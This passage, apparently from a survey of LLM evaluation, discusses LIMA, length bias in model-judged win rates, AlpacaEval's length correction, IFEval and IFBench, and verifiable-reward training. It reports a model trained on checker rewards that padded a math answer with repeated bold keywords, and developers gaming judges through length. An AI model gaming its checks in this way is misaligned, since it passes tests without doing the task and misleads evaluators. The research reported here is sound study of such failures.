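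The average grades lay between 3 and 4, and the descriptions of those two grades differ mainly in how much detail they require. If the extra data had reduced the model's mistakes without making its responses longer, the grades might hardly have moved. Format can't fully explain the grades, because wikiHow articles are full of headings and lists, yet training on them led to lower grades than training on Stack Exchange. The flat line is good evidence that more examples from one website did not raise ChatGPT's helpfulness grades, but weaker evidence that further tuning could not improve the model.

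Two measures had already given conflicting results during tuning. As training on the 1,000 examples went on, LIMA assigned lower probability to Stack Exchange answers it had not seen, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but ChatGPT gave LIMA's responses higher grades. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose the final version by hand, using 50 development prompts.

Their experiment with conversation bears more directly on where an ability comes from. None of the 1,000 tuning examples was a dialogue, yet LIMA could hold a conversation, though it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. (Adding six examples also helped with requests that dictated a structure.) They argue that so few dialogues could only have brought out a capability the model already had. This is a good argument, similar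 to the one about FLAN's base model, which matched FLAN on trivia after ten solved questions. However, the test covered just ten conversations, and the researchers graded the turns themselves.

### People's choices and exam questions

The case for preference judgements is that they test models on what people use them for. LIMA's prompts included requests for a shakshuka recipe and a comic monologue about a power company. A high score on multiple-choice questions gives little idea of how a model will handle either. A judge can consider tone and completeness as well as correctness. Comparing responses with reference texts can't easily replace these judgements, because no set of references covers every acceptable answer.

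*MetaAI* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that users care whether a chatbot can pass a law exam or write Python code that matches the specification, and that people's preferences are a poor measure of these abilities. The critic checked every reference in LIMA's bibliography and concluded that the researchers had run no benchmark tests, though human evaluation is the most expensive kind of test.

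The critic also objects to the comparison with RLHF, arguing that developers use RLHF to make harmful, false or abusive responses rare, and that a win rate barely measures this. A chatbot that is slightly better on most prompts but abuses the user on one in ten can still win the comparison. Zhou and colleagues tested safety separately with 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80% of LIMA's responses safe, including 6 of the 10 responses to prompts with malicious intent. The rival models answered the same prompts, but the paper gives no safety figures for their responses, so LIMA's 80% can't be compared with theirs.

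In the comments, one person pointed out that tests such as MMLU measure capabilities, which alignment training as then practised did not improve. The critic agreed that these tests don't measure alignment and said they were only examples of using a standard test for a given ability. Another commenter thought human evaluation was better than most benchmarks, since nobody knows how many test questions have leaked into training data and many benchmarks are badly made. This commenter added that GPT-4 was the best model available, so competing with it at all meant competing at the highest level. A third observed that the superficial alignment hypothesis does not include a claim that harmful responses would be eliminated. The critic answered that the hypothesis is vague and that its corollary, that a small set of examples can "sufficiently" tune a model, is false. But the critic conceded that the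 paper does not define "sufficiently" and that a model which responds safely 80% of the time might meet a lower standard.

LIMA's defenders also have a reason to want the missing tests. If tuning hardly affects knowledge, as their hypothesis holds, models tuned on 1,000 and on 52,000 examples should get about the same score on MMLU. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) later reported such tests on Llama 2 7B. The base model scored 46.6 on MMLU, compared with 46.7 after tuning on LIMA's data and 47.0 after tuning on all of Alpaca's. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the base model scored 39.0, the Alpaca version 40.3 and the LIMA version 48.5. The MMLU scores fit the hypothesis, but its defenders have to explain the LIMA version's gain on TruthfulQA, perhaps as a change in which kind of internet writer the model imitates.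 As the critic argued, a win rate alone could not have shown these results.

### Longer responses win more often

Zhao and colleagues tested a deliberately crude way of choosing tuning data. They tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses among Alpaca's 52,000. They then compared this model with versions tuned on other data, using 1,030 prompts and GPT-4 as judge. The model tuned on the longest responses wrote 225 tokens on average.

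| Rival's tuning data | Rival's average response (tokens) | Longest-response model wins | Tie | It loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 86 | 72.4 | 12.4 | 15.2 |
| The 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo rated best | 100 | 67.7 | 16.5 | 15.8 |
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 212 | 46.3 | 25.4 | 28.3 |

Selecting training examples by length alone beat both selecting them by a model's ratings and LIMA's careful selection by hand. The resulting model's lead was largest over the model with the shortest responses and smallest over the one whose responses were nearly as long, as one would expect if the judge simply favored longer responses.

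Zhao and colleagues reject that explanation. They point out that the LIMA version lost even though it wrote almost as much. When they asked people to disregard length, the longest-response model beat the full Alpaca version in 71.0% of 425 judgements. During tuning on a rewritten version of the same data, responses mostly got shorter while the win rate rose. Finally, using Mistral 7B as the base model, they asked the full Alpaca version to write a given number of paragraphs, to make the lengths similar. It then averaged 197 tokens but still lost to the longest-response model, which averaged 184.

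The researchers call these tests conclusive. The tests do show that length wasn't the only factor, but the Mistral figures suggest that it had a large effect. Before the adjustment, the model tuned on the longest responses won 78.8% of comparisons with the full Alpaca version and lost 9.5%, a lead of 69 points. Afterwards it won 56.3% and lost 23.2%, a lead of 33 points. Against the version tuned on the 1,000 best-rated examples, a similar adjustment reduced the lead from 53 points to 13. These are rough estimates, because the instructions may have changed the quality of the responses in other ways. In a different test with Llama 2, the researchers prevented the competing models from ending a response before the 150th token, and the lead over full Alpaca fell only from 57 points to 49.

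All this affects LIMA's best comparison, with Alpaca 65B. The responses in LIMA's tuning data average 531 tokens, about ten times as many as those in Alpaca's. At 7 billion parameters, the model tuned on LIMA's data wrote 212 tokens and the one tuned on Alpaca's wrote 86. If the 65-billion-parameter versions differed similarly, some of LIMA's 63.5% win rate may reflect a preference for longer answers. That would fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, because if tuning teaches format, and length is part of format, 1,000 long examples should be enough to win. But a test that depends so much on format is also the most likely to make tuning look superficial.

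### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval is a widely used automatic version of the preference test. For each of 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's response with a fixed baseline response, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives a probability that the tested model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model compared with itself gets 50%.

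AlpacaEval's designers at first did not control for length, because people showed a similar preference for longer answers in the data they had analysed. This became a problem once developers were competing on the leaderboard. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model could raise its score by writing more. Without changing GPT-4 Turbo's parameters, they told it either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, and compared both with its ordinary responses. Its win rate was 22.9% when concise, 50% with its ordinary responses and 64.3% when verbose.

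Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the two responses had the same length. They fit a regression to the judge's past decisions, in which the probability that a model beats the baseline on instruction *x* is

*P*(win) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(*d* / *s*) + ψγₓ), with σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, *d* is the difference in length between the two responses, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length influenced the verdict. Because the tanh function flattens out, each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The last term adjusts for how easy or hard each instruction is for the baseline. To correct the score, the researchers remove the length term and average the result over all the instructions.

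Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, so θ and ψ are zero, but its responses are one standard deviation longer and φ is 0.8. The regression gives *P* = σ(0.8 × 0.76), or about 65%. Without the length term, it gives 50%.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% under the same instructions. An older version of GPT-4, which wrote about half as much as GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained twenty places. Openly available models that had gone through RLHF lost the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

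A correction like this can create new ways to cheat. A developer could truncate a model's bad responses so that the regression would attribute the losses to length and raise the score. Dubois and colleagues restrained the length coefficient slightly to prevent this. Corrected win rates also still depend somewhat on length. Claude 2.1's rose from 18.2% when concise to 30.3% when verbose, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length moved one small model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

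It is hard to decide how much of the length effect is an error, because a longer answer may contain details that the user wanted, and the correction takes away credit for those as well. Dubois and colleagues defend the correction by comparing rankings with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with the site rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement could still be chance (*p* = 0.07), but it suggests that length had affected the model judge's choices more than it affects people's. The comparison doesn't rule out a length bias in people's votes.

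### Layout and the judge's other habits

Zhao and colleagues also showed that a win rate can rise with no increase in length. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve each of their 1,000 long responses while preserving the content, for example by adjusting the level of detail or adding bullet points. Llama 2 7B had an AlpacaEval win rate of 3.16% when tuned on the originals and 6.00%, with slightly shorter answers, when tuned on the rewritten responses. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had tuned from the same base model on 27,000 examples and about 3 million preferences, scored 4.96%. The stated purpose of the rewriting was to improve style, structure and detail, but it may also have corrected some mistakes.

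Judges have other habits unrelated to content. Some favour responses with lists, and some favour whichever response comes first, so careful researchers randomise the order or run every comparison both ways. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji compared crowd workers, experts and language models as judges of deliberately flawed answers, and found a worrying bias in how the judges rated answers with factual errors. Researchers have also fooled model judges with responses that had no content. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a later and larger study, reports that model judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

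Two tests can also disagree when both use a GPT-4 model as judge. On AlpacaEval, Llama 2 13B scored 5.64% after tuning on LIMA's data and 3.90% after tuning on all of Alpaca's. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades single responses from 1 to 10, the Alpaca version scored slightly higher, at 5.40 compared with 5.18 for the LIMA version.

### Rankings and judges in 2025 and 2026

Chatbot Arena turns its votes into ratings like those of chess players. Under the usual formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. The site avoids some of LIMA's weaknesses because the public keeps writing new prompts, but style also influences its voters. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group that ran the site, examined why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low when many people's experience suggested otherwise. When the group added length and the use of markdown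 (the markup for headings, lists and bold type) to its statistical model of the votes, the ranking changed.

The defence of the AlpacaEval correction is weaker because length also affects the Arena ranking, which Dubois and colleagues took as their standard. They also warned that internet users may focus on surface features. A close match with Arena shows that a model judge reproduces the public's preferences well, but not whether those preferences were based on content.

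In 2025 the site extended the method to tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* notes that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and adds controls for the number of emojis and for sentiment, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The site planned to offer this control in every category of the leaderboard. But Arena acknowledges that the analysis is observational. If better answers also tend to be more cheerful, the analysis cannot fully separate the two, and controlling for cheerfulness will remove some of the credit for quality.

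Statistical controls also don't correct for selective reporting. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average. If the developer publishes only that rating, the error will look like an improvement.

Another approach is to give the judge a reference answer to the prompt. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this with answers written by GPT-4o. They tested 11 openly available model judges on five datasets where people had already chosen the better of two responses, and ran each comparison in both orders. With a standard prompt and no reference, the judges agreed with people 72.3% of the time. With a reference and detailed instructions on how to use it,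 they agreed 79.1% of the time. Agreement was 73.7% with the new instructions but no reference, and 74.0% with a reference but little guidance, so most of the gain came from combining the two.

References helped weak judges most. Mistral 7B matched people's choices 47.0% of the time with the standard prompt, slightly below chance, and 69.6% with references. Llama 3.1 70B improved only from 85.2% to 85.9%. Agreement between the judges also rose, from 76.6% to 81.4%. The method brings preference scoring closer to measuring accuracy, since the reference serves partly as an answer key, but whoever writes the references also influences what counts as a good response.

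Shi and colleagues used such judges for training. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small 2024 model that Meta had already tuned, and tuned it further on about 60,000 responses written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. In a second step, the small model generated several responses to each prompt, ranked them with the help of the references, and was trained to prefer the ones it had ranked highest. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 25.0% to 53.9% after the first step and to 73.1% after the second.

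This procedure did not change the model's pretraining, so anyone who measures instruction following by win rate should credit further tuning with the 48-point gain. LIMA's supporters used the same kind of measure to argue that tuning adds little. They could reply that the small model had picked up DeepSeek-V3's manner of answering, and few people would conclude from a 73.1% win rate that an 8-billion-parameter model had become more capable than GPT-4. But if manner alone can raise a win rate that far, LIMA's win rates are not good evidence about capability either.

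## Tests of constraints that a program can check

A program checks the responses in IFEval, so the score does not depend on a judge's taste, as a win rate does. Zhou and colleagues at Google (a different Zhou led the LIMA study) kept instructions such as "write at least 25 sentences" and left out ones such as "write with a funny tone", because two readers could disagree about whether a response followed them.

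The 25 types of constraint fall into nine groups. Most concern length, keywords or layout, such as a minimum number of words, a forbidden word or an exact number of bullet points. Some odder types require the model to write entirely in lowercase, repeat the request before answering it, or avoid commas.

The test has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each. The researchers attached randomly chosen constraints to basic requests such as "write an essay", then used a language model to find illogical combinations and removed them. They also used a model to vary the wording, since a tested model might otherwise do well by recognising one way of phrasing a word limit. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

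Arbitrary constraints avoid a problem that Webson and Pavlick found with academic tasks, where a model could ignore the prompt and still guess what to do. Few long responses lack commas by accident, so a long response without any is fairly good evidence that the instruction had an effect. Meeting a generous limit is weaker evidence. One IFEval question, about who built the first artificial ice rink, must be answered in fewer than 487 words. A sample response gives the name, place and year in a single line, as it probably would have done without the limit, and it would have passed even with the wrong name.

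### Four scores from one set of responses

Under strict checking, the program examines the response exactly as the model wrote it, so it can fail a response that most people would accept. For example, if a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that last sentence in bold, the response fails because the asterisks that mark the bold type break the match.

Loose checking allows for such cases by testing eight versions of the response, made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, any combination of these, or nothing. The response passes if any version passes. An opening such as "Sure, here it is:" then no longer causes a failure, but some responses that break the constraint also pass. If the limit is 100 words and the model writes 105, eight of them in the first line, the response passes because removing that line leaves 97, though the user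 still gets all 105. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

Either check can produce a score by instruction or by prompt. The first is the share of all constraints that the model met, and the second is the share of prompts on which it met every constraint. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, the word "harbour" and no commas, and the response meets only the first two requirements, it scores 67% by instruction and 0% by prompt.

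If a model meets each constraint with probability *p*, independently of the others, it meets all *k* constraints in a prompt with probability *p*ᵏ. For a prompt with three constraints, a model that meets each one 90% of the time will meet all three 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time. Real failures may not be independent. If every prompt has three constraints and the model meets 90% of all constraints, the share of prompts in which it meets all three could be as low as 70%, if no two failures fell on the same prompt, or as high as 90%, if the model always failed all three constraints together.

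In November 2023, GPT-4 met 83.57% of the constraints under strict checking, and it met every constraint in 76.89% of the prompts. Loose checking raised these scores to 85.37% and 79.30%. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 55.76% and 43.07% under strict checking.

A published "IFEval score" may be any of the four, or their average, as in Han and Huang. The choice can change the result considerably. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of Tülu 3, an openly documented model family, with only supervised tuning scored 68.4% by prompt with strict checking and 79.5% by instruction with loose checking.

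### Six examples in the LIMA study

Before IFEval, Zhou and colleagues at Meta had noticed a similar weakness in their model, LIMA. It answered many development questions well but could not consistently follow requests that specified the structure of the answer, such as summarising an article in bullet points. They added six training examples with formatting constraints, including a product page with the sections "Highlights", "About the Product" and "How to Use". They tried a few structured requests afterwards and found that the responses had greatly improved.

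The LIMA paper's appendix prints two of these requests with the model's responses before and after the addition. One asks for a coffee shop's marketing plan with five named elements, from goals to a timeline and budget. Before the addition, LIMA wrote a fluent executive summary of a plan for "Java Jolt Coffee Bar" and listed different elements from the ones requested. Afterwards, it wrote a plan under the five requested headings, although the tuning data contained no marketing plans. A program that checked for the headings would have failed the first response and passed the second.

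Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis can argue, as with the 30 added dialogues, that so few examples could only have brought out an ability the model already had. LIMA also seems to have followed some of these requests before the examples were added, since the researchers write only that it could not follow them consistently.

Someone who credits tuning can point to the same result. Before the researchers added the six examples, LIMA did not reliably do what users specified. On this measure, they had not tuned it "sufficiently", and more tuning supplied what was missing. The LIMA researchers write that six examples can "make or break" the ability to produce text with a complex structure.

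The two readings of the six examples differ in what they count as an ability. Pretraining supplied the ability if having it means the model can be brought to do something with little effort, but tuning supplied it if having it means the model does that thing reliably when asked. The evidence is slight, since the paper gives no success rates and the researchers judged the responses themselves. But the requested headings are part of the instruction, as the allowed labels were in Kung and Peng's tests, so a supporter of the hypothesis can't dismiss the gain as only format.

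### New constraints, lower scores

By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that developers had taught their models IFEval's 25 constraints rather than how to follow instructions in general. They knew of at least one technical report, for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, that described generating training data from IFEval's list of constraint types.

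IFBench has 58 new constraints and 300 prompts. Some of the constraints came from people who used language models, and others were written to cover skills such as counting and copying. The prompts add these constraints to requests that real users had typed into a chatbot and that were left out of the public release of that data. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. One constraint requires twice as many statements as questions. Another requires every word's length to be a prime number, and a third requires the last word of each sentence to be the first word of the next.

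GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 82.4 on IFEval but 28.9 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the familiar constraints.

The gap alone does not establish this, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult constraints. Many people who can easily leave out commas would struggle to write using only words with a prime number of letters. A fairer comparison would use new constraints as easy as the old ones.

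Their training experiments are better evidence. In one, they trained models on 29 further constraints, plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's own. Using all of IFEval's constraints gave the best score on IFEval, but the number included had less effect on IFBench. In another experiment, they changed only the numbers inside the constraints. For instance, some models were trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. These models consistently did worse than models trained on the range used in the test. A model that had fully learned to follow "at most *N* sentences" should not need training on particular values of *N*. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as, or better than, training on exactly those values.

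### Using the checker as a reward

A program that scores responses can also be used to train a model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such a program in place of RLHF's learned reward model. Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from a public tuning dataset and added up to six constraints to each, avoiding contradictory pairs. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the programs rewarded each response for the constraints it met. Training then raised the probability of responses that scored better than the rest of their group. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

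The researchers started from three base models and three models that had already been through post-training. A dash means that a model had no score before training.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, tuned | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2, tuned | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
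| Llama 3.1 8B, base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2, base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

All three tuned models improved on both tests, so the training had some effect beyond the constraints they were trained on. The gains were uneven, though. Tülu's IFBench score rose from 7.0 to 48.1 on constraints about individual words, but only from 45.3 to 53.1 on counting. More variety in training helped, and so did combining up to five or six constraints in a training prompt, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.

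Some of the "new" test constraints closely resemble earlier ones, however. The training list and IFBench both include an instruction to put a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. Another training instruction is to use one keyword once and another twice, which IFBench extends to four keywords. IFBench also repeats IFEval's instruction to answer with one of several options, adding that the model should give no explanation. Part of the improvement is therefore transfer to constraints that closely resemble those in training. Similarly, which tasks counted as "unseen" for FLAN depended on how Wei and colleagues grouped tasks into clusters.

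The type of post-training mattered too. Pyatkin and colleagues compared RLVR with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Both methods started from the supervised-tuned version of Tülu and used the same prompts and checking programs. DPO reached 76.89 on IFEval and 25.2 on IFBench, while RLVR reached 85.77 and 28.6. RLVR's advantage was much larger on IFEval, which tests the familiar constraints.

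The results for base models are the most relevant to the dispute. Without any supervised examples of good responses, these models nearly matched the tuned models on IFEval and did better on IFBench. That seems to fit the view that pretraining supplies the ability, since RLVR can only reinforce responses the model produces. If all 16 responses to a prompt fail completely, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

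But a model can begin with easy constraints and build up to harder ones, so its final abilities need not have been present at the start. The base models also used a prompt telling them to reason before answering and could write longer outputs, which may explain their lead on IFBench. The table omits the base models' scores before training, which would be the most useful figures. Pyatkin and colleagues say they could not test these models before training because the models had no chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply.

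As a partial substitute, Peng and colleagues let two tuned models attempt each IFEval prompt up to 64 times and counted a success if any response met every constraint. This score was over 20% higher than the score for a single attempt. They take the difference to show that the models can already produce correct responses and that reinforcement learning can make them more frequent. But a model with only a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). Such a model can produce a correct response, but it would be of little use to someone who asks once.

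### Meeting the constraints without answering

Pyatkin and colleagues print a response that shows what can go wrong when the checker provides the only reward. The prompt is a mathematics problem about a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each. The shop sells 25 more pots for each yuan it takes off the price, and the model must find the price cut that maximises daily profit. The response must also meet other constraints, including a length of at least 972 words, four keywords, at least five uses of the word "interview", and at least six highlighted sections.

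The correct answer is a reduction of 19.6 yuan, for a profit of 10,404 yuan. The model instead kept repeating the words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold type. Such a response can pass every check if it is long enough, but it would get no credit when graded against an answer key or by a judge.

A good response can also fail because of a comma. Suppose a user asks for a letter of condolence without commas, and the model writes a kind, sensible one that begins "Dear Ruth,". The letter fails the strict check but passes the loose one because the comma is in the first line. A comma in the middle would make it fail both. Whether this is too harsh depends on why the user made the request. The comma does real damage if the text is going into a file that uses commas to separate columns, but it hardly matters if the user only wanted short sentences. The program scores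 the letter the same way in both cases, and it would rank the bold keywords above the letter.

Such extreme responses may be rare, but average quality also fell. Training on constraints lowered Tülu's AlpacaEval win rate from 33.5% to 21.3%. Its accuracy fell much less, from 84.3% to 83.2% on GSM8K and from 68.7% to 66.4% on MMLU. The trained Qwen base model had a win rate of 1.1%, even though it scored higher than GPT-4.1 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute its poor results on other tests to its lack of ordinary post-training.

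They also removed the constraints from the prompts and had GPT-4.1 grade how well each response answered what was left. It gave higher grades to Tülu's responses from before the training. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained model, because some of the lost quality comes from following constraints the grader was not shown. For example, if a user wants a summary in which each word begins with the next letter of the alphabet, any response that complies will read worse than an ordinary summary.

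To limit the drop in win rate, the researchers added a reward model that scores general quality. A response that met the constraints earned an extra point if its quality score was above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. The win rate recovered to 31.6%, but the IFBench score was only 30, compared with 44.6 for constraint training alone and 25.5 before any constraint training. The loss on IFBench, which they call slight, is about three-quarters of the gain from constraint training alone. Shorter training may explain part of the loss, since they report this model after 1,100 steps and their runs averaged about 2,000.

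### Constraints that need a reader

A simple program can't check many of the things people ask for, such as a friendly tone. Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, argues that existing tests emphasise the quality of responses and overlook constraints. His test, FollowBench, covers style and situation as well as format, adds constraints to an instruction one at a time, and relies partly on a model to judge the results. Even the constraints that a program can check are mostly written for English, as *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) points out, and some, such as rules about capital letters, don't apply to Chinese.

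Peng and colleagues' method, VerIF, uses programs to check "hard" constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check "soft" ones such as style. The programs give a response 1 if it meets all the hard constraints and 0 otherwise, and the model gives it 1 or 0 for the soft ones. The reward is the average of the two scores.

The researchers first tested this division on their own benchmark, also called IFBench but unrelated to Pyatkin's. Each item contains an instruction and two responses, and the checker has to pick the response that follows the instruction better. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, programs alone were right 60.6% of the time and QwQ alone 31.5%. When it broke only soft constraints, programs were right 13.2% of the time and QwQ 48.1%. The combination was right 58.1% of the time overall, so it was still a fallible source of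 rewards.

The training set contained about 22,000 instructions, with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Most of the constraints came from using a model to identify those that an existing response already satisfied, which avoids impossible combinations. About 78% of the constraints were soft.

The supervised-tuned version of Tülu 3 rose from 68.4% to 84.5% in strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval. It also improved on conversations in several languages, although all its training instructions were single requests in English. Training with the model judge on soft constraints alone, with no reward for length, format or keywords, raised the IFEval score to 76.2%. This result is some of the best evidence that models have a general habit of attending to constraints and that post-training can strengthen it. Training with programs alone reached 74.7%, but left most of the constraints in the data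 unrewarded.

Pyatkin and colleagues' training lowered Tülu's AlpacaEval win rate, but VerIF raised it from 7.9% to 22.0%. Tülu's GSM8K score also rose with VerIF, from 78.8 to 83.4. The two projects started from different stages of Tülu's post-training, so VerIF's soft constraints may not explain the difference, though they reward some of the qualities that a judge notices. Unlike Peng's version, Pyatkin's had already been trained on preference data and had a high win rate that could fall. The two versions finished with almost the same win rate, 21.3% for Pyatkin's and 22.0% for Peng's, though differences in the test setup make a direct comparison risky. When Peng and colleagues trained a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, its win rate fell slightly, from 16.6% to 15.5%.

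Using a model as a checker also makes the results depend on a judge again. When the researchers replaced QwQ with a larger model that does not reason at length, the trained Tülu scored only 76.9% on IFEval.

### Scores in 2026

IFEval no longer separates strong models well. In June 2026, the aggregator LLM Stats listed Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, at 95.0%. Top scores on IFBench are lower, so models have more room to improve. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranks Grok 4.3 first on its *IFBench Benchmark* results page with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each.

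Different models lead on most other tests. Ai2, the institute where several of IFBench's designers work, published a wider set of Artificial Analysis's results in May 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 77.1%, while Claude Opus 4.7 and two other leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. Yet Opus 4.7 was close to GPT-5.5 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis explains that developers concentrate on coding and tool use, and that precise instruction following rarely improves as a result.

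Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June that its index would put more weight on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. The company's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* uses the later version of the index, whose ten tests do not include IFBench, so it reveals little about how well these newer models follow constraints.

On this measure, those who credit tuning have the stronger evidence. The most capable models do not score highest, though one would expect them to if pretraining supplied almost all of the ability. Pyatkin and colleagues used targeted training to bring a small 2024 base model to 53.7%, close to the scores of the leading Claude models of spring 2026, though different groups ran the tests.

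Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis can answer that a low score may reflect a model's priorities rather than its abilities. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, many models write a usable recipe but break the rule. They may already have been able to do either before post-training, which may only determine whether the recipe or the rule takes priority.

One of Pyatkin's experiments offers some support for this reply. After constraint training, the tuned Qwen model scored 45.9 on IFBench when the task and the constraints came together. It scored 71.7 when it already had an answer to the task and was asked separately to rewrite it to fit a constraint. The model could evidently meet many constraints that it missed when doing both jobs at once, although the separate requests may also have been easier because they contained fewer constraints. But the version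 trained from the base model scored slightly lower on separate requests (50.0) than on combined ones (55.8), so competing priorities can't explain all the failures.

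## One base model, two measures, opposite rankings

LIMA's win rates are hard to interpret because most of the models it was compared with had different pretraining. Several groups have avoided this problem by changing only the tuning of a single base model, and they scored the results in more than one way. Their base models date from 2019 to 2024, and newer ones have long overtaken them. The comparisons can still show whether two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders, and whether anything besides the measure explains the reversal.

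### Academic tasks and customers' requests

Ouyang and colleagues tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN data and, separately, on about a million examples from the much larger T0 data. They scored several saved versions of each model with the reward model they had trained to predict their labellers' choices. For each dataset they kept the highest-scoring version, which in both cases had been trained on 896,000 examples. This selection gave the models tuned on academic data a good chance of pleasing the labellers, who judged the responses next.

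The test requests came from customers trying out OpenAI's models. Labellers rated the FLAN and T0 versions above plain GPT-3, and about level with GPT-3 given a well-chosen set of worked examples before each request. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for such examples, so tuning on 896,000 academic examples improved ratings about as much as two hours of trying out prompts. Labellers preferred InstructGPT, which the researchers had trained with RLHF, to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time.

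Ouyang and colleagues explain this partly by the mix of requests. About 57% were for brainstorming or open-ended generation, such as writing a story, while about 18% were for classification or question answering. Academic datasets favour classification and question answering because these tasks are easy to score automatically. The researchers add that such datasets rarely contain the variety of inputs that real users care about.

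A win rate depends on this mix as well as on the models. Suppose the FLAN version won half of its comparisons on classification and question answering. It would then have to win about 16% of the rest to reach 22% overall. If the proportions were reversed, so that 82% of requests were classification or question answering, its overall win rate against the same model would be 44%.

The researchers also gave their models academic tests. The table shows some results for the largest models when prompted without worked examples. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. The last column shows InstructGPT, which the researchers made by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

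| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE, language inference (accuracy) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

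Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, yet GPT-3 scored higher on reading comprehension and translation. Mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's tuning raised its reading comprehension score on SQuADv2 by 16 points but barely changed the labellers' preferences.

However, some of the reversal comes from wording. If the reference answer is "25 to 44", the response "People aged 25 to 44" is correct but has an F1 of only 0.75. When the prompts included worked examples, which show the expected form, InstructGPT roughly matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 (69.9 against 69.8) and came close on DROP (33.3 against 35.3). The model trained by reinforcement learning alone was still almost 18 points behind on SQuADv2, which looks more like a real loss of ability.

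Labellers also noted whether responses met explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. InstructGPT models met them more often than GPT-3 did, so constraint following and preference agreed, though people judged both. The researchers also noticed that InstructGPT did worse when a request combined several constraints, such as one for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

The academic results don't include the FLAN and T0 versions, which might well have beaten InstructGPT on tasks like those in their tuning data. A full test of the reversal needs scores on both measures for every version.

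### MPT models scored both ways

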